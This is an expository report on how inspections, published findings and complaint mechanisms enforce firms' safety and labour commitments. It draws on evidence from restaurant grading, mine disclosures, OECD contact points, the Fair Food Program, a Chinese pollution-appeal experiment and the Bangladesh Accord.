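Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not reached. This made the recovery in Los Angeles look like an effect of the grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the same model to the rest of Southern California, they found an equally large "effect" in counties that had not changed their grading policies.

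They also found a fault in the model. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders as a second comparison, but their model assumed that these and food-borne illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In fact, one was rising and the other falling. A full comparison takes the change in Los Angeles minus the change in its neighbours for food-borne illness, then subtracts the same difference for other digestive disorders. Using the logarithm of hospital admissions, in which −0.19 is a fall of about 17%, this gives

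(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01.

Ho and colleagues report 0.02 from unrounded figures. The original model, with the same neighbours as the comparison, gives −0.28.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They acknowledged that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across the region. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) explains why this is hard to believe. Los Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors needed months to grade them. An effect that spread from the city should have appeared there first and reached other counties gradually. Instead, the original model shows an effect of the same size across Southern California in the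 first quarter of 1998.

The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that grades cut hospital admissions by 20%. A 10% reduction remains quite possible, because the new estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.1. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the higher scores are now weaker evidence of better hygiene, because the hospital data no longer rule out lenient inspectors as the explanation. The Transparency Policy Project describes other work by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

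The evidence that diners react to grades is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2020) found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp affected consumers, and that a more prominent alert affected them further. A conference abstract of the paper reports that posting scores reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring San Francisco restaurants relative to others. It also reports that the alert reduced them by a further 9%, and that restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive another.

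### Mine-safety records for investors

Investors may never meet the people a firm endangers, but they can make it more expensive for the firm to raise money. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so the law changed only where investors would find them.

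*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to report in this way with mines whose owners did not. Woody, summarizing the working paper in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, gives the number of SEC-registered owners as 151. Relative to the other mines, theirs received about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and had 13% fewer injuries. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the mines did change how they worked.

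Share prices suggest that investors were paying attention. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems*, looked at announcements that a mine had received an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone before it is fixed. The announcement reduced the mine owner's market value by an average of 0.39%.

The mines were not randomly assigned, and SEC-registered owners may have become more careful for other reasons at the same time. But because the information was already public, the study suggests that a publisher can strengthen an existing disclosure by putting it in a document that its audience already reads. Disclosure to investors is less promising when a breach mainly endangers outsiders and is unlikely to cost the firm much. Privately held firms also have fewer investors who can sell as soon as bad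 news appears.

### What to publish, and when

A single inspection grade is quick to read, but it hides whether a restaurant lost points for rats or for a missing sign, and it is only as reliable as the inspector. Ho and colleagues cite Figlio and Lucas (2004), who found that school grades affected house prices at first but less over time because the grades were so erratic. Raw findings let experts check the inspector's reasoning, though few customers will read a long technical report. Publishing a short summary along with the full findings serves both groups.

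Naming firms in published findings matters because customers can't tell which ones to avoid if a trade body reports only that 20% of its members failed an inspection. Totals can still show whether an industry is improving, and firms may speak more frankly if they know they won't be identified. In an industry with only five firms, though, readers may guess the names anyway.

Quick publication warns people while they are still in danger. Publishing only after the firm has made repairs rewards it for working fast, and may be safer if the finding describes a weakness that criminals could exploit. But it also gives the firm a reason to leave the repairs unfinished, because that keeps the finding unpublished. A fixed publication date avoids this, and the publisher can report the state of the repairs on that date, much as the Bangladesh Accord published repair plans for individual factories.

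A right of reply protects firms from inspectors' mistakes, such as misreading a gauge or visiting the wrong building. The firm could have two weeks to correct factual errors and write a response that appears beside the report. If it can reply as often as it likes before publication, however, it can block the report by continuing to reply.

Redaction creates a similar conflict, which also arises when outside evaluators report on AI companies. Firms have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, such as trade secrets and the personal details of staff, and they usually know best which details are sensitive. But they may also want to remove details that are merely embarrassing. It is therefore better for the firm to propose redactions and for someone else to decide on them, and for the published report to mark each redaction and state the reason for it. Otherwise readers can't tell a report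 with no serious findings from one whose serious findings the firm removed.

### Does publication punish candid firms?

Publishing findings can backfire if the firms that look hardest for problems end up with the worst records. For example, customers might choose a firm that published two faults because it barely looked over a careful competitor that published twelve. This may be part of the reason Responsible Care's members appeared to pollute more than other chemical companies.

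Economic theory gives a reason to hope that firms will publish their results even when they can choose not to, as long as they cannot lie. Suppose four restaurants have hygiene scores of 95, 85, 75 and 65. If none of them posts its score, diners assume each has the average, 80. The best restaurant gains by posting its 95, which lowers the average of the rest to 75. The restaurant with 85 then gains by posting too, and then so does the one with 75. Diners can now work out that the last restaurant is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

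*Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of a voluntary restaurant grading system, found that the better A restaurants tended not to display their grades, while weaker As and better Bs did. The researchers' preferred explanation is that the best restaurants can leave a grade off display to show that they don't need to advertise it. Diners then can't assume that a restaurant with no grade on display did badly, and may mistake a poor restaurant for an excellent one. Letting the inspector publish every result prevents this.

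Publishing inspectors' findings does not stop firms from improving their figures without becoming safer. Dranove and colleagues (2003) concluded that public report cards on heart surgery made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A surgeon can keep his published death rate down by turning away very sick patients, without getting better at surgery.

The OSHA and mine studies show that publication doesn't always work this way. Government inspectors recorded the violations and citations, so employers could not lower those numbers by writing less in their own files. The risk that a firm will record less is greater when publication relies on problems the firm itself detects and records.

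A rough calculation shows what it takes to keep such a firm honest. Suppose publication of a problem costs the firm H. If the firm leaves the problem out of its records, outsiders discover it with probability d, and the firm then suffers H plus an extra sanction C for hiding it. Ignoring any benefit from learning about the problem, a profit-seeking firm records it only if

H < d × (H + C), or equivalently C > H × (1 − d) / d.

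With H at $10 million and a 20% chance of discovery, the sanction for concealment has to exceed $40 million. An inspector can lower that figure by checking records against interviews and raw data, which raises d. A publisher can lower it by treating candid firms more gently, for example by stating prominently that the firm found the problem itself and has already fixed it. If this halves the cost of publication to $5 million for a firm that reports its own problem, while a firm caught hiding one still faces the full $10 million, the sanction only has to exceed $15 million.

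## Complaints by affected people: procedure, use and results

People who live or work with a problem know about it even when the firm leaves it out of its records. A right to complain lets them report it, and the body that receives complaints needs few resources until somebody files one. But a complaint must pass through several stages before it changes anything, and many people with good grounds for complaining never file one.

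### From filing to follow-up

For example, a cook at the restaurant chain that advertises nut-free kitchens might notice that a supplier has switched to a flour containing almonds, and want to tell the restaurant association's complaints panel.

The rules of standing determine whose complaints a panel will hear. If only customers may complain, an employee who has seen a problem in a company's storeroom has to find a customer to complain for her, and that customer has never seen the storeroom. Letting staff, unions and charities complain as well brings in people who know more or whom the company can't fire. A wider rule also admits competitors with a grudge, but the panel can reject weak complaints.

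She might prefer to file anonymously, but then the panel may be unable to ask her which branch she means or tell her what happened. She keeps most of the benefit of anonymity if the panel knows her name but doesn't share it with the chain. This protects her less in a small workplace, because if only two cooks handle the flour, the manager will guess who complained. The panel can make guessing harder by visiting several branches or by raising her point during a routine inspection.

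Next the panel decides whether the complaint is admissible. It checks that the chain made the promise, that the complaint contains enough detail to investigate, and perhaps that the cook has already raised the matter with her employer. Requiring people to go to the company first clears up misunderstandings with little effort, but it also reveals the cook's identity to her manager.

Investigating a complaint raises the same problems of notice, scope and access as an inspection. A panel that can enter the storeroom can test the flour and read the invoices. Without that power, it depends on what the two sides submit, and the chain holds nearly all the documents.

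The panel might then mediate, helping the two sides reach an agreement, or decide the case itself. Mediation can produce practical solutions that no rule provides for, such as a shared list of approved suppliers. But the chain can refuse to take part, and a cook negotiating with her employer has little bargaining power. A decision doesn't need the chain's consent. It also makes the promise's meaning clear to everyone, so the next complainant doesn't have to argue about whether "nut-free" covers traces in flour.

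The right remedy depends on who complained. A diner who had an allergic reaction may want payment, while the cook may want the restaurant to use different flour. Some firms would rather pay one complainant than change a profitable practice, so a panel concerned with safety needs the power to require the change even when the complainant would settle for money. Someone then has to return, preferably more than once, to check that the firm has made the change.

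Protection from retaliation has to start before a worker files a complaint and continue well after the case ends. A manager can punish her without dismissing her, by giving her the worst shifts or by not renewing her contract six months later. His motive is hard to prove, so a scheme can presume that worse treatment soon after a complaint is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

Losses compound from stage to stage. If three-quarters of complaints pass each of five stages, about 24% (0.75⁵) reach the end.

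### National Contact Points: mediation without compulsion

Complaint bodies differ most in what happens when a firm refuses to cooperate. National Contact Points can do very little about a refusal. Governments set up these offices to promote the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) code of conduct for multinational companies, which covers subjects such as human rights, employment, the environment and consumer interests. The code consists of recommendations from governments, not commitments written by companies, but it resembles a voluntary commitment in that it does not itself legally bind companies.

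Anyone from any country can bring a case about a company operating in or from one of the 52 countries that have a contact point. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) sets out five steps. If several countries are involved, their contact points agree which one will lead. The lead office then assesses whether the issues deserve further examination. If it accepts the case, it offers its "good offices", usually mediation. It then publishes a final statement, which may contain recommendations and, in some countries, a finding on whether the company observed the code. Finally, it is supposed to follow up.

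Contact points received 120 cases in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58 in 2020. Individuals brought 71% of them, up from 23% a year earlier. The OECD credits the rise partly to publicity about the system. It is too early to know how these cases will end, because most of the cases closed in 2025 had begun years before. The closed cases had the following outcomes (the two mediation figures are calculated from the published percentages).

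| Outcome of cases closed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All closed cases | 56 |
| Not accepted | 26 |
| Accepted and concluded | 30 |
| Accepted cases that went to mediation | about 12 |
| Agreements that followed mediation | about 3 |
| All agreements, with or without mediation | 7 |

One in eight closed cases ended in agreement. At the initial assessment, contact points had accepted 86% of the closed cases from non-governmental organisations and 63% of those from trade unions, but only 39% of those from individuals. The OECD suggests that individuals struggle to build a viable case and may misunderstand what contact points can deal with. Broad rules on who may complain are less useful to people who have to prepare their complaints without help.

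More companies now agree to mediate. A company's refusal was the main reason for 39% of failures to reach agreement in 2025, down from 59% in 2024 and 64% in 2023. But mediation now leads to agreement less often. The OECD's previous annual report, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*, lists agreements in eight of eleven mediated cases in 2023 and four of seven in 2024. In 2025, mediation produced agreement in about three of twelve. Companies that would once have refused may now attend without intending to concede anything, although with so few cases the drop could also be due to chance.

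When the parties don't agree, the contact point's main tool is its final statement. In April 2021 an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch contact point about Uber. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025 the contact point found that Uber had fallen short of the code in how it handled drivers' earnings, blocked their accounts and consulted them. It recommended changes, including steps towards a living wage, and planned to follow up a year later. Uber faced no penalty from the contact point if it ignored the recommendations.

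Contact points made seven such determinations in 2025, all against the company involved. Like other published findings, they matter to a company only if a customer, investor or government acts on them.

The record on follow-up is poor. Sixteen of the cases that ended in 2024 had plans for follow-up, but contact points followed up on recommendations in only six cases in 2025. The company had carried out every recommendation in two of the six and none in another two. In the remaining two, the contact point reported each side's views without reaching a conclusion. Cases are also slow, with those concluded in 2025 taking 883 days on average. That was about six months less than in 2024, but the recommended time is 12 to 14 months.

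None of these figures is a count of remedies. The OECD explains that agreements are often confidential, and that they may provide compensation, a change in how the company checks for risks, or only further dialogue. The benefit can also be indirect. In a Swiss case from 2024, a food and hotel workers' union complained that the bank Lombard Odier had invested in a hotel operator accused of dismissing strikers and having some of them imprisoned. The bank agreed to join other investors in pressing the operator to respect the code. This may have helped the strikers considerably, but the agreement did not itself reinstate anyone.

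Complainants can also obtain a remedy after the official process has failed. In 2019, three organisations complained to the British contact point that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers, had readmitted a Thai company accused of abuses in Cambodia. Mediation failed, and in 2022 the contact point found that Bonsucro had breached the code. After the contact point followed up, the parties resumed talks in January 2025 and later reached an agreement outside its process. Counting only the results recorded in final statements would leave out this agreement.

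OECD Watch, an international network of campaigning organisations, follows the cases from the complainants' side. Its annual review covers complaints led by communities and non-governmental organisations, so it leaves out most of those that individuals bring. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) finds that many complaints have contributed to remedies and to changes in business practices, but that contact points perform unequally from country to country. Its main conclusion is that governments should replace the voluntary standards with binding rules. The OECD places more weight on the record number of cases, faster handling and the increase in recommendations, which measure how active the contact points are. The small number of agreements and the missing follow-ups support OECD Watch's more pessimistic view of what complainants obtain, although the network has an interest in stricter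 law.

### The Fair Food Program: buyers who must stop buying

The Fair Food Program backs complaints on American farms with a commercial sanction. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, created it originally for tomato pickers. Large buyers, including supermarket and fast-food chains, sign binding contracts with the coalition. They agree to pay a small premium that goes to the workers, and to buy covered produce only from growers that follow the programme's code of conduct. If a grower loses its good standing, the buyers must stop buying from it.

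Farmworkers can call a hotline at any hour. The Fair Food Standards Council, a separate body that also inspects the farms, answers the calls, so the person who hears about a violent supervisor can also investigate him. The council can require a grower to correct the problem and can suspend a grower that refuses. Workers learn about the code of conduct and the hotline in sessions held during paid time, and the code forbids retaliation.

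Buyers in the programme have already agreed to stop buying from suspended growers, so enforcement doesn't depend on persuading shoppers to boycott. The threat to a grower depends on how much it sells to those buyers. Take a grower that sells $10 million of tomatoes a year, $6 million of it to buyers in the programme. If suspension forces it to sell that $6 million elsewhere at a 20% discount, it loses $1.2 million a year, far more than it costs to replace a supervisor. If only $1 million goes to those buyers, the same discount costs it $200,000. The design works best when a few buyers dominate a market and all of them have signed. It also requires someone with the power to make them sign, which the coalition gained by campaigning against well-known brands.

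The council publishes the programme's figures on complaints and how quickly it resolves them. It has the best access to the facts, but it is reporting on its own performance. To check the figures, an outsider would have to interview workers, including some who never called. The Bangladesh Accord gives garment workers a complaint procedure backed by a similar contract between buyers and workers' representatives.

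### The Data Privacy Framework: complaints about firms that certify themselves

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The 2023 EU-US Data Privacy Framework lets an American company receive this data if it certifies to the US Department of Commerce that it will follow a set of privacy principles. The framework replaced Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, which the EU's highest court struck down in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American government surveillance. Joining is voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its promise, as it did under the two earlier schemes.

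Suppose a woman in Lyon finds that an American recruitment site holds a false record about her. She can complain to the company, which has 45 days to reply. If the reply doesn't satisfy her, she can go to an independent dispute body for free, or ask her national data-protection authority to raise the matter with the American authorities. She can seek binding arbitration only for claims that the earlier steps have left unresolved.

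The arbitrators can order the company to give the complainant access to her record, or to correct, delete or return it. They cannot award her damages, and she has to pay for any lawyer she hires. Hardly anyone would go to such trouble over one wrong entry, so even if there were no arbitrations at all, that would be weak evidence that companies keep to the principles.

For many complaints, the company chooses the dispute body from among several providers and pays it, so the providers have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors had. The framework's advantage over the National Contact Points is that a public enforcer can act when a company ignores a ruling. The dispute body can report the company, which may then face a federal order. But the remedy for an individual is small, and a company that mishandles a million people's data can often satisfy the one person who complained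 by correcting that person's record.

### What a low number of complaints means

A firm that receives few complaints may be behaving well. Its workers or customers may also have failed to notice the breaches, may not know where to complain, or may be afraid to. The number of complaints is roughly

breaches × share that somebody notices × share of those that somebody reports.

The number of complaints alone may not show which of two restaurants is more careful. If a careful restaurant has 4 breaches a year, and people notice all of them and report half, it receives 2 complaints. A careless restaurant with 100 breaches a year also receives 2 complaints if staff notice a fifth of the breaches and report a tenth of those they notice.

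Researchers at Rutgers use a two-by-two grid to sort industries by whether violations and complaints are high or low. A complaint system directs inspectors well if industries fall into the two cells where the levels match. The dangerous cell is the one with many violations and few complaints, because an agency that follows complaints will stay away from places that need inspection. Rutgers researchers compared 4,876 Oregon wage claims from 2010 to 2020 with estimates of how often employers paid less than the minimum wage. Several of the industries with the highest estimated violation rates had some of the lowest complaint rates.

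The best-known study comparing complaints with actual violations is by David Weil and Amanda Pyles (2005), who examined American workers' complaints about pay and safety. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) summarises their result as showing that violations explained very little of the variation in complaint rates. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers the same two areas of law, likewise found that compliance accounted for a relatively small share of complaint activity. This matters because American regulators depend on complaints, which prompted 78% of inspections by the federal wage regulator in 2004 and 19% of those by the workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, between 2006 and 2016.

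The number of complaints an agency receives can greatly understate how many workers are affected by violations. *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) reports a survey of workers in American shops and restaurants, 38% of whom had experienced a violation. Of those affected, only 26.5% complained to anyone, mostly to management, and 1.4% went to a state or federal agency.

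Complaints to an employer can be useful because a manager can fix a wage slip the same day, but they usually leave no record that an outsider could count. An older survey of low-wage workers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York found that 95.5% of those who complained did so orally to a supervisor or employer (reported in National Employment Law Project (NELP), 2015).

The same survey, NELP's *Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers*, helps explain why many people don't complain. It reports that 43% of the workers who had complained to their employer or tried to form a union suffered illegal retaliation, such as dismissal, suspension or a threat to cut their pay or call the immigration authorities. It also found that 20% of workers had experienced a serious problem but made no complaint. Half of them feared losing their job, and 36% thought that complaining would make no difference. Businesses can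 be afraid to complain too, as when suppliers keep quiet about a supermarket because they depend on it as a customer.

A worker may also stay silent because she would bear all the risk of complaining while everybody shared the benefit, as Weil and Pyles also noted. For example, suppose the ventilation system breaks in a workshop of 50 people. A repair is worth $200 to each of them, and a complaint has a 50% chance of bringing it about, so the worker who complains expects to gain $100. If she also has a 5% chance of losing her job, which would cost her $10,000, she expects to lose $500, so she says nothing. Yet the workshop as a whole would expect to gain $5,000 from her complaint. A union or a charity can solve this problem by complaining on everyone's behalf, because it considers the benefit to all the workers and has no job to lose.

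Grittner and Johnson found evidence that fear keeps workers from complaining and that employers respond when complaints fall. In July 2005, immigration agents in Goldsboro, North Carolina, posed as OSHA officials and called construction workers to a mandatory safety meeting. They arrested the undocumented workers who came. Complaints to OSHA then fell sharply at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers and stayed about level elsewhere.

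Grittner and Johnson ran a stronger test using Secure Communities, a programme that required local police to share the fingerprints of people they arrested with the federal immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013. Within farming, construction and manufacturing, the study compared industries with larger and smaller shares of Hispanic workers before and after each county joined. The estimates imply that complaints fell by at least 18% in an industry whose workers were all Hispanic, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. Serious injuries, measured by the inspections they triggered, rose by at least 16% on the same comparison. Inspectors also found more safety violations, which suggests that employers spent less on safety once they had less reason to fear a complaint.

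The data describe industries within counties, so they can't show that the workers who stopped complaining were the ones who got hurt. But anyone who looked only at complaints would have concluded that these workplaces were becoming safer. The effects disappeared where a union represented the workers. Weil and colleagues similarly found that unionized workers complained to the government eight times as often as non-union workers. Unions may, however, be more common where complaining is easier for other reasons.

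A legal ban on retaliation is not enough to overcome workers' fear of it. American law has long forbidden employers to punish workers for complaining to OSHA, but Grittner and Johnson describe enforcement of that ban as practically non-existent. According to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024), more than 22% of American workers say they would not report unsafe conditions for fear of retaliation. The article also describes the work of the legal scholar Daiquiri Steele, who proposes that agencies rely on their own regular checks instead of waiting for workers to come forward.

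Complaints still provide useful information. Across the industries that Grittner and Johnson studied, complaint rates were higher where injury rates had been higher the year before. A large number of complaints is a good reason to visit, but a small number is harder to interpret without other evidence, such as injuries, confidential surveys or a few random inspections. Knowing who complained also helps. If only the permanent staff complain at a company with a thousand temporary workers, the temporary workers probably had problems that they didn't report.

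### Public and private appeals in China

Complaints might have more effect if they were public. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a nationwide experiment on polluting firms in China. The Chinese government requires the country's largest industrial polluters to install equipment that measures their emissions automatically, and the readings are published every hour. Local regulators therefore had the information they needed to find violations, but more than a third of the firms still broke a limit at some point in 2019.

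The experiment included all 24,620 firms in the monitoring system and ran from May to December 2020. The researchers randomly assigned about five-sevenths of the firms to a private group, about a seventh to a public group and about a seventh to a control group. When a firm in the private group broke a limit, a volunteer complained privately by sending the regulator a direct message, using the regulator's website or hotline, or telephoning the firm. When a firm in the public group broke a limit, a volunteer posted about it on Weibo, a social media site similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator. Volunteers took no action against firms in the control group.

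Graduate students checked the readings before anyone complained, to remove false alarms such as a spike from a machine shutting down. More than half of the apparent violations were false. Volunteers then filed 2,941 appeals, using similar scripts for the public and private ones.

On an average day, about 9.4 of every 1,000 control firms broke a limit. Private appeals reduced this by about 24%, to 7.1, and public appeals by about 62%, to 3.6. Public appeals also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in firms' emissions by 12.2% and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7%. Private appeals had small and statistically insignificant effects on these concentrations. Nearly all the improvement came from firms that had broken limits in the weeks before the experiment.

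Visibility seems to explain much of the difference. The researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. Regulators replied to 15.5% of the ordinary posts and about 40% more often to the promoted ones. Promotion also made regulators over 60% more likely to document an inspection or audit at the firm. In some of the private messages, the senders threatened to take the matter to higher officials, but this made no measurable difference.

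Buntaine and colleagues attribute the results to the pressures on local regulators in China. Local politicians want growth and may discourage strict enforcement, but a protest about pollution can end an official's career. A complaint that thousands of people might see therefore makes enforcement the safer choice for the official. Private complaints by telephone to the firm worked about as well as private complaints to the regulator, which suggests that hearing of a complaint directly did not make firms take it much more seriously.

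The researchers also tested whether regulators had just moved their attention from one group of firms to another. If inspectors skipped their usual visits to answer appeals, firms without appeals might pollute more, and the comparison with the control group would then exaggerate the benefit. The researchers therefore varied the share of firms open to appeals. In 60% of cities, volunteers could complain about 95% of the monitored firms, and in the other cities they could complain about roughly 70% of them.

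Control firms in the 95% cities did not break limits significantly more often than those in the 70% cities. Monitoring stations that the firms could not influence recorded about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air in the 95% cities, although this estimate is imprecise. There is no sign in these results that pollution moved to firms without appeals. The results are less informative about the effect of going from no organised appeals to a few, because many firms were at risk of an appeal even in the 70% cities.

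Not every complaint should be public. The volunteers did not risk their jobs by complaining, and they complained about official readings that students had checked. A worker who posts about her employer on social media takes a much greater risk, and a false accusation can hurt a careful firm before anyone corrects it. A complaint body could instead keep the complainant's name confidential and publish the allegation after a basic check, along with the firm's deadline for responding.

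The firms could also reduce pollution cheaply, because most large polluters already owned the necessary equipment and sometimes switched it off to save energy. More importantly, they were breaking legal limits, so a regulator could fine them. Public complaints about a voluntary promise may embarrass a company, but they can't lead to enforcement by a regulator that has no power over it.

### Harms that complaints reach poorly

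During the eight months of the Chinese experiment, other citizens filed 271,859 pollution appeals. Only 5,478 of them, or 2%, concerned violations by the monitored firms, which produced over three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Most of the others were about bad smells or dirty water near people's homes. A reading slightly over the limit at a power station, which residents could look up but not smell or see, drew little attention.

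Hidden harms are even harder to complain about when the data are not public. Someone who develops a lung disease twenty years after breathing dust at work may never connect the two, and a person refused a job by faulty software may think another applicant was better. To use a right to complain, these people need information, such as a notice that software made the decision. Staff and outside inspectors can also bring some of the missing complaints if the rules of standing let them act on a breach that did not affect them personally.

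Some breaches cost each victim too little to justify a complaint. A company that overcharges a million customers by $2 each gains $2 million. If writing a complaint takes an hour, almost nobody will do it to recover $2, and the company can refund those who do without changing its prices. Letting one organisation complain for everybody helps, as does basing the remedy on the total harm instead of the named complainant's loss. National Contact Points accept a high share of organisations' cases, which suggests that organisations can also prepare better complaints, though they may choose easier cases too.

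A system that receives complaints only from people who have been harmed cannot alert anyone to a danger before it causes harm. Suppose a chemical company breaks its promise to maintain a safety valve, and this raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without an explosion is still 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, so the system would almost certainly receive no complaints in that decade, even though the risk had grown tenfold.

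A complaint body can accept a company's broken safety promise as sufficient grounds for a complaint. The complainant then only has to show, for example, that the company promised to test a valve every March and didn't. This requires a promise precise enough to check and a person who knows whether the company kept it. That person will usually be an employee.

An effective complaint procedure also requires speed. In July 2021, a research organisation complained to the Norwegian contact point on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar. The groups argued that the telecommunications company Telenor had not properly examined the risks before deciding to sell its Myanmar business to an investment group with a history of working under authoritarian governments. The contact point published its final statement in December 2025, long after Telenor had left the country. It agreed that Telenor's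 checks had been insufficient and recommended continued work on a scheme to support people endangered by their digital records.

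## The Bangladesh Accord: inspections, publication and complaints under one contract

The Bangladesh Accord combines inspections, public disclosure and a complaint right in one contract. Clothing brands chose to sign it after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Dhaka in April 2013.

Cracks appeared in the walls the day before the collapse. According to IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on*, workers raised the alarm and were told that the building was safe. Other people who worked there left, but the garment workers had to go back in. All eight floors then collapsed, killing 1,134 people and injuring thousands.

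Croucher, Houssart and colleagues (2018), in *Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord*, report that an audit company acting for a large North American brand had audited Rana Plaza in 2011 and 2012. Brands' audits of many factories that later came under the Accord had also missed problems that the Accord's inspectors found. The way the industry grew may partly explain this. Kabeer (2020), in *The evolving politics of labour standards in Bangladesh*, describes how early owners opened factories wherever they could rent space, very often in residential buildings. An auditor trained to read wage records is poorly placed to judge whether such a building can carry the weight of a factory.

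Three weeks after the collapse, two global trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, met with the brands. The Accord came into force that May with 43 brands, and the number later passed 200.

### What the brands and the factories have to do

The contract is between the brands and the unions. The factories are separate companies that did not sign it, and they cooperate because the brands, their customers, insist.

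James and colleagues describe the Accord's procedure, which begins when engineering firms it hires inspect a factory's fire safety, wiring and structure. Their report leads to a repair plan with a deadline for every defect, which is "immediate" for jobs that take hours or days and up to a year for complex ones. The Accord publishes the plan and the factory's progress on its website. Its own engineers, who numbered more than 100 by 2016, then visit every three or four months. A factory that does too little receives a series of warnings, and if these fail, the brands must stop buying from it. By October 2016 the Accord had begun this warning process with 472 suppliers, and brands had cut off 41.

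The threat of losing business is much stronger because the brands act together. Suppose a factory earns $500,000 a year from five brands of equal size and needs $300,000 of repairs. If one brand leaves, the factory loses $100,000 a year, and the owner may prefer to look for another customer rather than make the repairs. If all five have to leave, the factory loses more in the first year than the repairs would have cost.

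The brands must also require their suppliers to make the repairs on time, and must pay prices that let the suppliers afford the work. For the first two years, the brands also had to keep their orders at roughly the earlier level, although the contract qualified this promise. If the unions think a brand has failed in its duties, they can take it to binding arbitration.

Public disclosure affects factories more than brands. The contract requires the Accord to publish inspection reports for all factories, but to keep confidential any information that links a brand to a specific factory. A reader can find out that a factory has no fire doors, but not which brands it supplies. The confidentiality protects the brands' business information but weakens public pressure on the companies that could most easily pay for the doors.

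### How many defects the factories repaired

By October 2016 the inspections had found almost 120,000 defects. The table combines James and colleagues' figures for first inspections and return visits.

| Type of defect | Found | Repair confirmed by an engineer | Reported as repaired, not yet checked | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 56,995 | 38,087 | 7,150 | 67% |
| Fire | 40,782 | 19,800 | 5,896 | 49% |
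| Structural | 20,717 | 5,028 | 4,447 | 24% |
| All | 118,494 | 62,915 | 17,493 | 53% |

Structural repairs were the furthest behind, although a structural failure destroyed Rana Plaza. Strengthening a column takes longer and costs more than replacing a cable, so the delay is not surprising. But the overall rate counts a loose cable and a weak column as one defect each, so it probably overstates how much the repairs had reduced the danger.

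Of the 1,551 factories inspected, 1,388 were behind schedule on repairs, most of them more than a year and a half after their first inspection. The brands could not have stopped buying from nearly all their suppliers, so in practice only the least cooperative factories faced that threat. Still, 1,183 of the late factories had completed at least half of their repairs, counting repairs that no engineer had yet checked.

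The Accord has since had several successors. The current one, the International Accord, also covers Pakistan and has 300 brands across both countries (International Accord, 2026), the most of any version. The International Accord lists the following figures for Bangladesh alone as of 30 September 2026.

| Bangladesh programme | Total |
|---|---|
| Brands that have signed | 248 |
| Factories covered | 1,766 |
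| Workers in those factories | 2.8 million |
| Inspections so far | 76,804 |
| Safety defects found so far | 297,126 |
| Average progress on repairs | 81% |

Some buildings can be very dangerous even when the average is 81%. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* acknowledges that hundreds of factories have yet to repair all the hazards that inspectors identified. New factories and inspections keep adding defects to the list, so the average is unlikely ever to reach 100%.

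### Complaints from workers

An engineer who visits every three or four months will miss a fire exit that a guard locks between visits, but the factory's workers will see it. The contract gives workers the right to complain confidentially or anonymously to the Accord's staff, who investigate and publish the status of each complaint.

The International Labor Rights Forum (2019), a campaign group, compared the Accord's complaint system with that of the state's factory inspectorate. Since 2014 the inspectorate had received 25 complaints, none about safety. The Accord had received 1,329, of which 917 concerned health and safety. The group suggests that people used the state system less because it did not allow anonymous or confidential complaints. That is plausible, but the Accord had also told over 1.6 million workers how to recognise and report hazards.

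The 1,329 complaints, made over roughly five years, average less than one for each of the 1,674 factories then covered. Fear probably kept many workers silent. The Forum found that factories had fired workers for warning about hazards, and that many of these workers would not have got their jobs back without the Accord's intervention. An owner who depends on the brands for orders has a strong reason to take a worker back when the Accord asks.

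Workers had filed over 4,000 health and safety complaints by November 2025, according to the International Accord's *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh* (2025). The category also covers violence at work, forced overtime and refusal of sick leave or maternity benefits. Complainants have obtained remedies including reinstatement, maternity payments and compensation for injuries and deaths.

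The number of complaints that investigators upheld is less clear. IndustriALL counts 1,831 as "successfully resolved", but that can mean a compromise, without a finding that the worker was right. The count may also cover a different period from the 4,000 figure or include Pakistan, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable success rate.

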